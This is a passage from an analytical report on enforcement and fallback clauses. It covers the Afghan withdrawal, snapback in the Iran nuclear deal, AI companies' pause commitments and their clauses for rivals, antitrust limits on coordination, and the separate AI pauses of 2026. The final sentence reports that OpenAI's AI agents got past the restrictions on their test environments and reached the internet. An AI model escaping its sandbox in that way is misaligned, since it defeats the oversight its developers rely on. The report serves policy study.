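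Officials also disagree about why the Afghan army collapsed. Biden said American troops should not die in a war that Afghan forces were "not willing to fight for themselves". SIGAR's interim report said the single most important factor was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which included both the Doha agreement and Biden's announcement. SIGAR also criticised Ghani for repeatedly replacing commanders with loyalists and for having no national security strategy for after the Americans left. These explanations are compatible, because soldiers who run out of food and ammunition, and whose commanders keep changing, may well stop fighting.

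In its final report, released in December 2025, the month before it closed, SIGAR repeated that the Afghan forces had collapsed quickly without a sustained American military presence, despite nearly $90 billion in security assistance. Two other reviews are unfinished. A Pentagon panel set up in May 2025 has completed its main interviews and gone through some 9 million documents (Anews' *Pentagon finishes key interviews in Afghanistan withdrawal inquiry*, 2026), but it has not published its findings. In August 2026 its chairman, Sean Parnell, said it had found hidden classified files about the Abbey Gate bombing, but he did not disclose their contents. Congress has given the independent Afghanistan War Commission another year, according to Khaama Press' *US Congress Extends Afghanistan War Commission's Mandate by One Year*.

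### What better plans could have saved

A better fallback would probably not have saved the Afghan government. The Taliban preferred winning to sharing power, two American presidents preferred leaving to enforcing the conditions, and the allies would not stay without the Americans. A supply system that Afghans could run themselves might have kept the army fighting longer, but the coalition would have had to start building it years before Doha.

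The evacuation was easier to improve. The coalition could have cleared the visa backlog in 2020, decided by the spring of 2021 whom to evacuate, and flown many of them out while the roads to the airport were still safe. A military review in 2024 reaffirmed that troops on the ground could not have prevented the Abbey Gate bombing. But the crowd at the gate was so large partly because governments had left so many departures to the last two weeks and a single airport.

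## The Iran nuclear deal and the automatic return of sanctions, 2015–2025

The guarantees in Sinai and the conditions in the Doha agreement failed partly because somebody had to decide to use them, and nobody was eager to. The diplomats who negotiated with Iran in 2015 tried to avoid this problem with a mechanism that became known as snapback. If one party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

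Iran reached the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Unlike the naval powers of 1922, the two sides gave up different things. Iran had to take centrifuges out of service before it got any relief and would need months to reinstall them, whereas an American president could restore American sanctions with a signature.

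### A year's warning

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to under 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for a bomb. The negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, a period known as its breakout time. Before the deal, American officials had estimated it at two or three months. Some proposals for AI agreements have since used the concept of breakout time.

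The text of the deal, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces, set these main limits:

| Limit | Level | Would end |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or about 200 kg of uranium | January 2031 |
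| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | None | January 2031 |

By a rough calculation, Iran would need about a year under these limits to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% purity, the usual benchmark for one bomb, takes about 4,700 units starting from natural uranium. Using the permitted stockpile of partly enriched uranium would save about 800. An IR-1 does 0.8 to 0.9 units of work a year, so 5,060 of them do between 4,000 and 4,600 and would need ten to twelve months for the remaining 3,900. The estimate depends on assumptions such as the concentration of uranium-235 in the waste (0.4% here), and it excludes the time needed to build the bomb.

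Within that year, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would have to notice a breach, and the other parties' governments would have to argue about it and respond.

### How the sanctions return

The deal and the resolution laid down these steps for a complaint against Iran:

1. A party takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve it.
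2. The complaint can then go to the foreign ministers, to a three-member advisory board, or to both at once, for another 15 days. The board's opinion is not binding.
3. The Joint Commission has up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A party that is still dissatisfied, and considers the breach significant, may stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.
5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
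6. If the Council does not adopt it, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

The whole procedure takes about 65 days if nobody extends the early stages, which fits comfortably inside a breakout time of a year.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China). Under the ordinary rules, Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran. But the vote in step 5 was on continuing the sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, even if the other fourteen members disagreed. Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent this. Both nevertheless voted for the resolution that set up this procedure, which passed by 15 votes to none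 on 20 July 2015 (UN Security Council, 2015).

The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had signed while the relief was in force. This reassured investors, who might otherwise have stayed away from Iran, but it also weakened the penalty.

Iran's protection was much weaker. It could also complain to the Joint Commission, and it had said it would treat any new or restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying "in whole or in part". But if it took a complaint to the Security Council, the only automatic consequence would be the return of sanctions on Iran. Its real fallback was to resume enrichment, which could give the other parties a reason to trigger snapback.

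In effect, snapback lowered the Western governments' assurance threshold but left Iran's where it was.

### The American exit

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions. Iran was still keeping to the main nuclear limits, as the IAEA had repeatedly reported. Trump objected to the deal itself, including its expiry dates and its omission of Iranian missiles.

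Snapback was useless against the American exit because the negotiators had designed it for an Iranian breach. The deal also stayed in force for the remaining parties, unlike the Washington treaty, which one country's notice had ended for everyone. Iran therefore remained under the limits but lost much of the trade it had accepted them to gain, because the restored American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. Few large European companies would risk their access to American banks and customers for the Iranian market.

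Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the deal, and in January 2019 they set up a company called INSTEX so that European companies could trade with Iran without moving money across the border or through an American bank. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold goods to Iran, and a sister company in Iran would match payments between Iranian companies in the same way. INSTEX could therefore cover European exports only up to the value of what Iran sold to Europe, which was little without oil. It completed its only transaction, an export of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020, and in early 2023 its shareholders decided to close it.

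Like the maritime powers in 1967, the Europeans tried to put together a guarantee after the crisis had begun. They had more time, but they could not order their own companies to trade with Iran.

### Iran's breaches

Iran waited a year after the American announcement, then began reducing its compliance in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and then enriched uranium to about 4.5%. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges. It described these steps as reversible and as a lawful response to the loss of sanctions relief.

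Iran's staged breaches exposed a weakness in snapback, which was all or nothing. Even if Iran enriched uranium to 4.5% instead of 3.67%, snapback could only restore all six resolutions. Iran had said it might then stop complying altogether, and it had also threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it accepts basic inspections. Each breach on its own looked too small to justify that risk.

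As a compromise, the European governments opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, but on 4 February the parties extended the discussions indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The complaint never reached the Security Council, and the European governments did not carry out their threat of snapback as Iran moved further from its commitments. In early 2021 Iran ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%.

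By the same rough calculation, enriching that uranium from 60% to weapons grade would take only about 120 separative work units for one bomb, which 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could do in ten or eleven days. Iran had also installed many faster centrifuges by then, so a 65-day complaints procedure no longer left any time to respond.

### The American attempt of 2020

In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran due to expire that October. The Council refused, and on 20 August the United States notified it of a significant Iranian breach. The notice was meant to start the 30 days.

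The United States had left the deal more than two years before it tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020, so the dispute was over whether it was still a "participant" with the right to do so. In a legal case that the United Nations (2020) circulated to members, it argued that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name, and that leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not alter a right that came from the resolution. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected this, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

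The Americans had a respectable case on the wording alone, since the resolution defines the participants by listing them and contains no procedure for removing one. But it makes little sense to give a remedy for broken promises to a party that has openly stopped keeping its own.

A rule in the resolution barring any party in breach from using snapback would have settled the 2020 dispute, but it might have caused more trouble later. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China argued that Britain, France and Germany had not kept their commitments either. Under such a rule, every notification could have led to a dispute over whether the complaining party had kept its own commitments.

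The episode also showed that an automatic penalty still depends on people accepting that its trigger has been met. In 2020, most governments acted as if it had not been met.

### Before the October deadline

The negotiators set the penalty, snapback, to expire before the obligations it was meant to enforce. It would end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The centrifuge limit was due to last three months longer, and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles more than five years longer.

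The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a later IAEA report that covers the deal's last months. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its basic inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

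Snapback would soon expire, and the process took 30 days in the Council, so Britain, France and Germany had to notify the Council by about 18 September if they wanted to use it. They offered to postpone the expiry by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let the inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not meet these terms, and the three countries notified the Council on 28 August.

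A deadline of this kind changes which side gains by waiting. Delay favoured Iran until the notification, because the threat would disappear in October. It then favoured the Europeans, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing. Iran therefore could not gain by staying silent, the way Japan had gained over the gun-calibre clause in 1937.

Iran did try to use the 30 days. On 8 September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi (2025) reported progress in talks on restoring inspections, and the next day he and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors could return to all declared sites. The Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it, nine voted against and two abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal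 to allow another six months failed by the same margin.

The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the deadline. Among other measures, they freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The European Union restored its own sanctions within days.

The end of September was probably not the best moment to use the threat. Inspectors were only beginning to negotiate their return, and the Cairo agreement was less than three weeks old. Without the expiry date, the Europeans could have waited to see whether Iran carried out the agreement. But they had already waited more than five years, and an open-ended threat might have achieved no more than the indefinite discussions of 2020.

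### Two versions of the law

Russia and China have never accepted that the sanctions returned. One objection, set out in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, was that a government had to complete the dispute procedure before notifying the Council. The Europeans replied that they had opened a dispute in January 2020 and that years of talks had not resolved it.

The expiry date made this disagreement much worse. Under the resolution, the whole Iranian file would close on 18 October 2025 unless the old sanctions had already come back. A valid notification would have brought them back in time and prevented the expiry, but without one there was nothing left to enforce after that date. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that Russia told the Council in September 2026 that the matter was closed. Britain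 maintained that the sanctions bound every UN member. Both positions follow from the same text, and no court or official has the authority to choose between them.

The negotiators had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not their enforcement. The old resolutions provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations. Both needed new appointments. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel in April 2026, and the committee still had no chair in September. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members supported it. France has said it will study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility, according to Siasat's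 *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), is a monitoring team of Western governments like the one that followed the end of the UN's panel on North Korea.

Snapback, which was meant to get round the veto in the Security Council, could also work only once. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Council, for the first time in twenty years. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* (2026) called the step largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any further sanctions.

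### Inspections since the sanctions returned

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November, Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had returned and had inspected many of the sites the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

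The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the new war made access even harder to restore. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June, and the IAEA expected to resume inspections, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But the two countries kept exchanging strikes and the talks broke down, according to ABC News' *Iran says it won't negotiate until its conditions are met* (2026).

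The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it cannot verify the whereabouts or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). That is more than forty times the weight the deal allowed, and the highly enriched part could yield nine or ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

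None of this proves that Iran is making a bomb. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged plants, but that nothing could replace access (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors are still working at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

The bombing probably did more than snapback to end inspections. The inspectors left because of the attacks, two months before the European notification, and some returned after the sanctions had come back. Iran's stated reasons also concern the attacks. It told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), and it has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for their strikes. Snapback still did some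 harm, since Iran had warned in September 2025 that it would end the Cairo agreement if the sanctions returned.

On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). According to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* (2026), by early December Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement, and Iran was refusing to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and an American naval blockade ended.

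### A fallback for one side

Snapback helped make the deal possible because it let Western governments lift sanctions knowing they could restore them without permission from Russia or China. The American delegate pointed this out when the Council adopted the resolution, according to a United Nations review of the year. Snapback did not win over the deal's American opponents, who were in power less than two years later.

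The effect of the threat on Iran is harder to judge. Iran kept to the main limits from 2016 until 2019, but at first it was also getting sanctions relief, so the threat may have added little. By the time Iran began breaking the limits, the United States had already restored the sanctions that hurt it most. Restoring the UN sanctions would isolate Iran further and give other governments a legal basis for penalties, but Iran had much less to lose than the negotiators had assumed in 2015. When the UN sanctions did return, Iran did not resume observing any of the limits.

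The deal could have given Iran a limited way to respond if another party withheld sanctions relief. An escalator clause like the one in the London treaty of 1930 might have let Iran raise its stockpile of enriched uranium by a fixed amount until relief resumed, with inspectors still in place and no risk of snapback. Western governments would have disliked this because any increase shortens the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. But the increase would have been capped, unlike the one that began in 2019.

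Such a clause would hardly have stopped Trump from leaving, since he preferred American sanctions to the deal. It might have mattered more to Iran and the Europeans, who still wanted something from the deal. Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the United States left, waiting for Europe to make up some of the lost trade, so in 2018 its interests had probably not yet determined whether it would stay in the deal.

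## AI companies' written conditions for pausing, 2023–2026

Unlike the parties to the Iran deal, who had a single text to argue over, the leading AI companies have no joint agreement to pause. Some have separately published the conditions under which they would stop training or releasing models, along with clauses that loosen those promises if a rival takes fewer precautions.

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for abilities that could be dangerous, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. They test because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but nobody can reliably predict which abilities a new model will have. Some developers have promised to stop if a model becomes more dangerous than their safeguards can handle. However, stopping is expensive and gives rivals time to get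 ahead.

### A scheme for stopping together

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to share this cost. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
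4. The developer contains the model and investigates why it failed, and all the developers add safeguards where they need them.
5. Work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. They could not let anyone download their frontier models, because they could not withdraw the copies.

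Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. A narrow definition of similarity would let a rival continue with a slightly different design, while a broad one might let a single failed test stop most of the industry. Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the trigger. A leader might declare a danger to hold its rivals back, and a trailing company might do so to catch up.

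Another difficulty is that capabilities could jump when large training runs resume if developers keep improving their methods on small models during the pause. The Washington treaty had a similar gap, since it let navies design ships they could not yet build.

### If one developer refuses

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer pause.

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | If one stays out | If one joins and then breaks the pause |
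|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | It faces criticism | It faces criticism, perhaps after an employee reveals the breach |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The contract does not bind it | It owes the others a penalty |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor has no access to its models | The auditor may detect the breach, and the contract may provide for damages |
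| Legal requirement | A law and a regulator | It cannot lawfully stay out where the law applies | The regulator can investigate and fine it |

Alaga and Schuett preferred any of the other versions to voluntary pausing, because even one developer that did not take part might cause severe harm. They doubted that companies would sign a binding contract with each other, and noted that a signatory could pay the penalty and keep training, though tying the penalty to revenue would make this less attractive. They thought the mutual auditor was the most promising compromise, but a developer might accept one only if its main competitors did too, which brings back the assurance problem. In the long run they wanted a law, although a government might tell its regulator to be lenient with the industry.

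One enforcement measure they discuss is for cloud providers to write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power while a pause lasts. This could work even against a company that had signed nothing, but it would have little effect on a developer with its own data centres.

No version lets developers that kept to the pause resume because someone else broke it. They have to wait until they reach the safety threshold. This makes sense if the danger lies in the models themselves, since a rival's recklessness does not make anyone else's model safer. But it leaves a company that complies pausing alone, with no fallback. The companies' published policies address this problem much more directly.

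### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), published in September, committed the company to pausing "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety measures for a given level of capability. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. It designed the tests to give warning slightly before a model reached the level of capability that concerned it.

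Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners during one. These promises were meant to make stopping possible, whereas navies and nuclear laboratories had worried about being ready to start again.

According to a footnote in the policy, it was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. The exception was an "extreme emergency" in which AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

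By May 2025 the exception was much wider. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that in this case "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own models would add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Otherwise Anthropic still had to pause training of more capable models if it could not yet protect them from theft to its own standard.

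The argument that one company adds little risk is reasonable for that company but not for the industry. Five developers could each point to a sixth to justify lowering their safeguards, and the small risks they add might together be large.

### The change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) called it the most significant update so far. Anthropic has since made smaller revisions, and the version described here is 3.4, in force since July.

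Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

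An appendix contains what remains of the duty to delay. Its first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
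| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table omits what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards or reveals little about them. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that freedom gives competitors little to rely on.

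The first commitment also weakens as Anthropic carries it out. A company six months ahead that delays for six months may have no lead left, and its obligation then ends. This protects Anthropic from being left behind, but the pause could end before the company has solved the safety problem.

The second commitment requires a lot of assurance. A company that is 90% sure of each of four independent competitors is only about 66% sure of all four, as in the five-party example at the start, and that is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

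Anthropic's 2025 policy already let it lower its safeguards because of a rival, so the new version is partly a more candid statement of the existing position. But it also reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could point to a dangerous competitor, so uncertainty about competitors favoured stopping. Under the new version, it usually has a duty to delay only when the evidence about competitors is strong, which means uncertainty favours continuing.

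### OpenAI's clause and other promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated that April, describes how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When announcing the update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still singled out the clause.

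OpenAI's trigger was narrower than Anthropic's from the following month, because it required a rival to have released a system, not just be close to building one. Outsiders can also check a release more easily than a prediction about a competitor's next model.

The wording may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its model Astra came close to a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A competitor without such monitoring would avoid that overhead, which gives a careful company a reason to want a way out of its commitments. Yet OpenAI has sometimes stopped without any assurance about its rivals. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and holding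 back a model when the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

Alaga and Schuett found that Google DeepMind's 2023 post on dangerous capabilities set no thresholds and made no explicit commitment to pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies including all three developers promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. A pause by one company did not oblige the others to do anything.

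### When every company has a way out

A clause that releases a company from its commitment when others fall short gives it a fallback if it ends up pausing alone. The company loses ground only until it notices what the others are doing and catches up, so it needs less confidence in them to promise a pause. In the opening example, this protection lowered the assurance threshold from two-thirds to a half. Some companies might not have made any promise without such clauses.

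Problems arise when every company has a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. Suppose company A releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and B uses its clause to weaken its own. C might have kept its safeguards if A were the only such competitor, but it now has two competitors with lower costs, and B's next release may also satisfy the condition in C's clause. Safeguards can therefore decline across the whole group while each company follows its published policy.

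Mistakes can spread in the same way. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of invoking their clause in a given year, whether for a good reason or because they have misjudged a rival, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one company's decision is enough to release the next, that is also the probability that the whole arrangement collapses within the year. Anthropic's 2025 clause carried a further risk because it covered a competitor that was only *about* to cross the line. Two companies with clauses like that could each lower their safeguards because they expected the other to.

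OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow the decline. If every other company kept its safeguards somewhat stronger than the least careful developer's, none would fall to that level, but that developer would still have a large influence on their standards.

The escalator clause of 1930 avoided much of this. It applied only to warship building by countries outside the treaty, and if one party built more in response, the others could increase their fleets in proportion. The AI companies have no joint agreement, so their clauses have no basis for distinguishing outsiders from fellow participants. Safeguards also cannot be measured in tons as warships can, which makes a proportional response hard to define. A safer clause might require an independent auditor to confirm the rival's breach, though the companies would first have to agree on the auditor. It might also limit how far the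 others could relax their safeguards, and end the exemption once the rival complied.

### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system could design its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily stop its work if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Felstead (2026) quotes the statement in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and examines whether American law would allow such coordination.

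Anthropic's "We expect that we would" is a prediction, not a promise. Its position is almost exactly that of a player in an assurance game, since it expects it would stop if the others stopped and could prove it. It would not expect much from stopping alone, which "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do next. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

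There are grounds for this fear. Felstead cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If that trend continued while one developer paused alone for six months, its rivals' models could by the end handle tasks nearly three times as long as at the start. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

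Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The terms of the pause would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

The passage Felstead quotes does not specify what the other developers should do if one secretly carries on. A rule for ending the pause might cover this, but ending a pause because the danger has passed is very different from ending it because somebody cheated. If one clause covered both, a company that wanted to restart could choose whichever reason was easier to argue.

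### The antitrust obstacle

Even if the companies agreed on all this, the agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. An agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

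Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on the version of the scheme. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because the companies have not agreed to anything. A pausing agreement carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict what another could produce.

The most useful parts of a pause agreement are therefore also the riskiest in court, because commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties all help to show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A company's lawyers could reduce the risk by removing them, but other companies would then have much less reason to believe that it would stop. Alaga and Schuett also advise American developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out, which rules out another possible penalty.

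Appealing to safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials chose not to.

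European law has a similar prohibition. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make their commitments without discussing them with each other, and learn of failed tests through an auditor. This may be one reason the existing promises appear in separate company documents, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep control of their terms.

The first of two remedies Felstead discusses is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The agencies have already opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Guidance would reassure companies about the federal agencies but would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

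The second remedy is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Complying with a legal duty is not a conspiracy, so the law would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The law would bind only the developers Congress can regulate, while Anthropic's conditions call for a pause in several countries. Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

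### Proposals for common standards

Since June the companies have put more emphasis on common standards. In September OpenAI called for international standards to solve collective action problems among developers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The same outlet carried headlines about weeks of safety discussions between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and about accusations that leading AI companies were slowing progress. Such accusations give the companies' lawyers another reason to be careful.

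On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a more detailed proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. They want common standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with limits that could change as safety techniques improve. Before crossing each set level of capability, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that this would let developers keep building better models without penalising the ones that took more precautions. It said it had paused its own training, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

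Common standards could reduce the need for release clauses, because a careful company would no longer have to guess what its rivals were doing. But Altman and Brockman did not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed legislation on the pace of development.

The trigger would also need improvement. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own results, but they came from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A limit based on such figures would depend on each company's own reports, much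 as the naval holiday relied on each navy to report the size of its ships.

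## The separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work more than once, and their leaders publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. But the pauses were not coordinated, because neither company stopped in response to the other and each decided alone when to start again.

The companies stopped different stages of the work. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and the training software rewards success. Inference means running a trained model.

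| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Other training |
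| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Safety research |

### OpenAI's pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got past the restrictions on their test environments and reached the internet.

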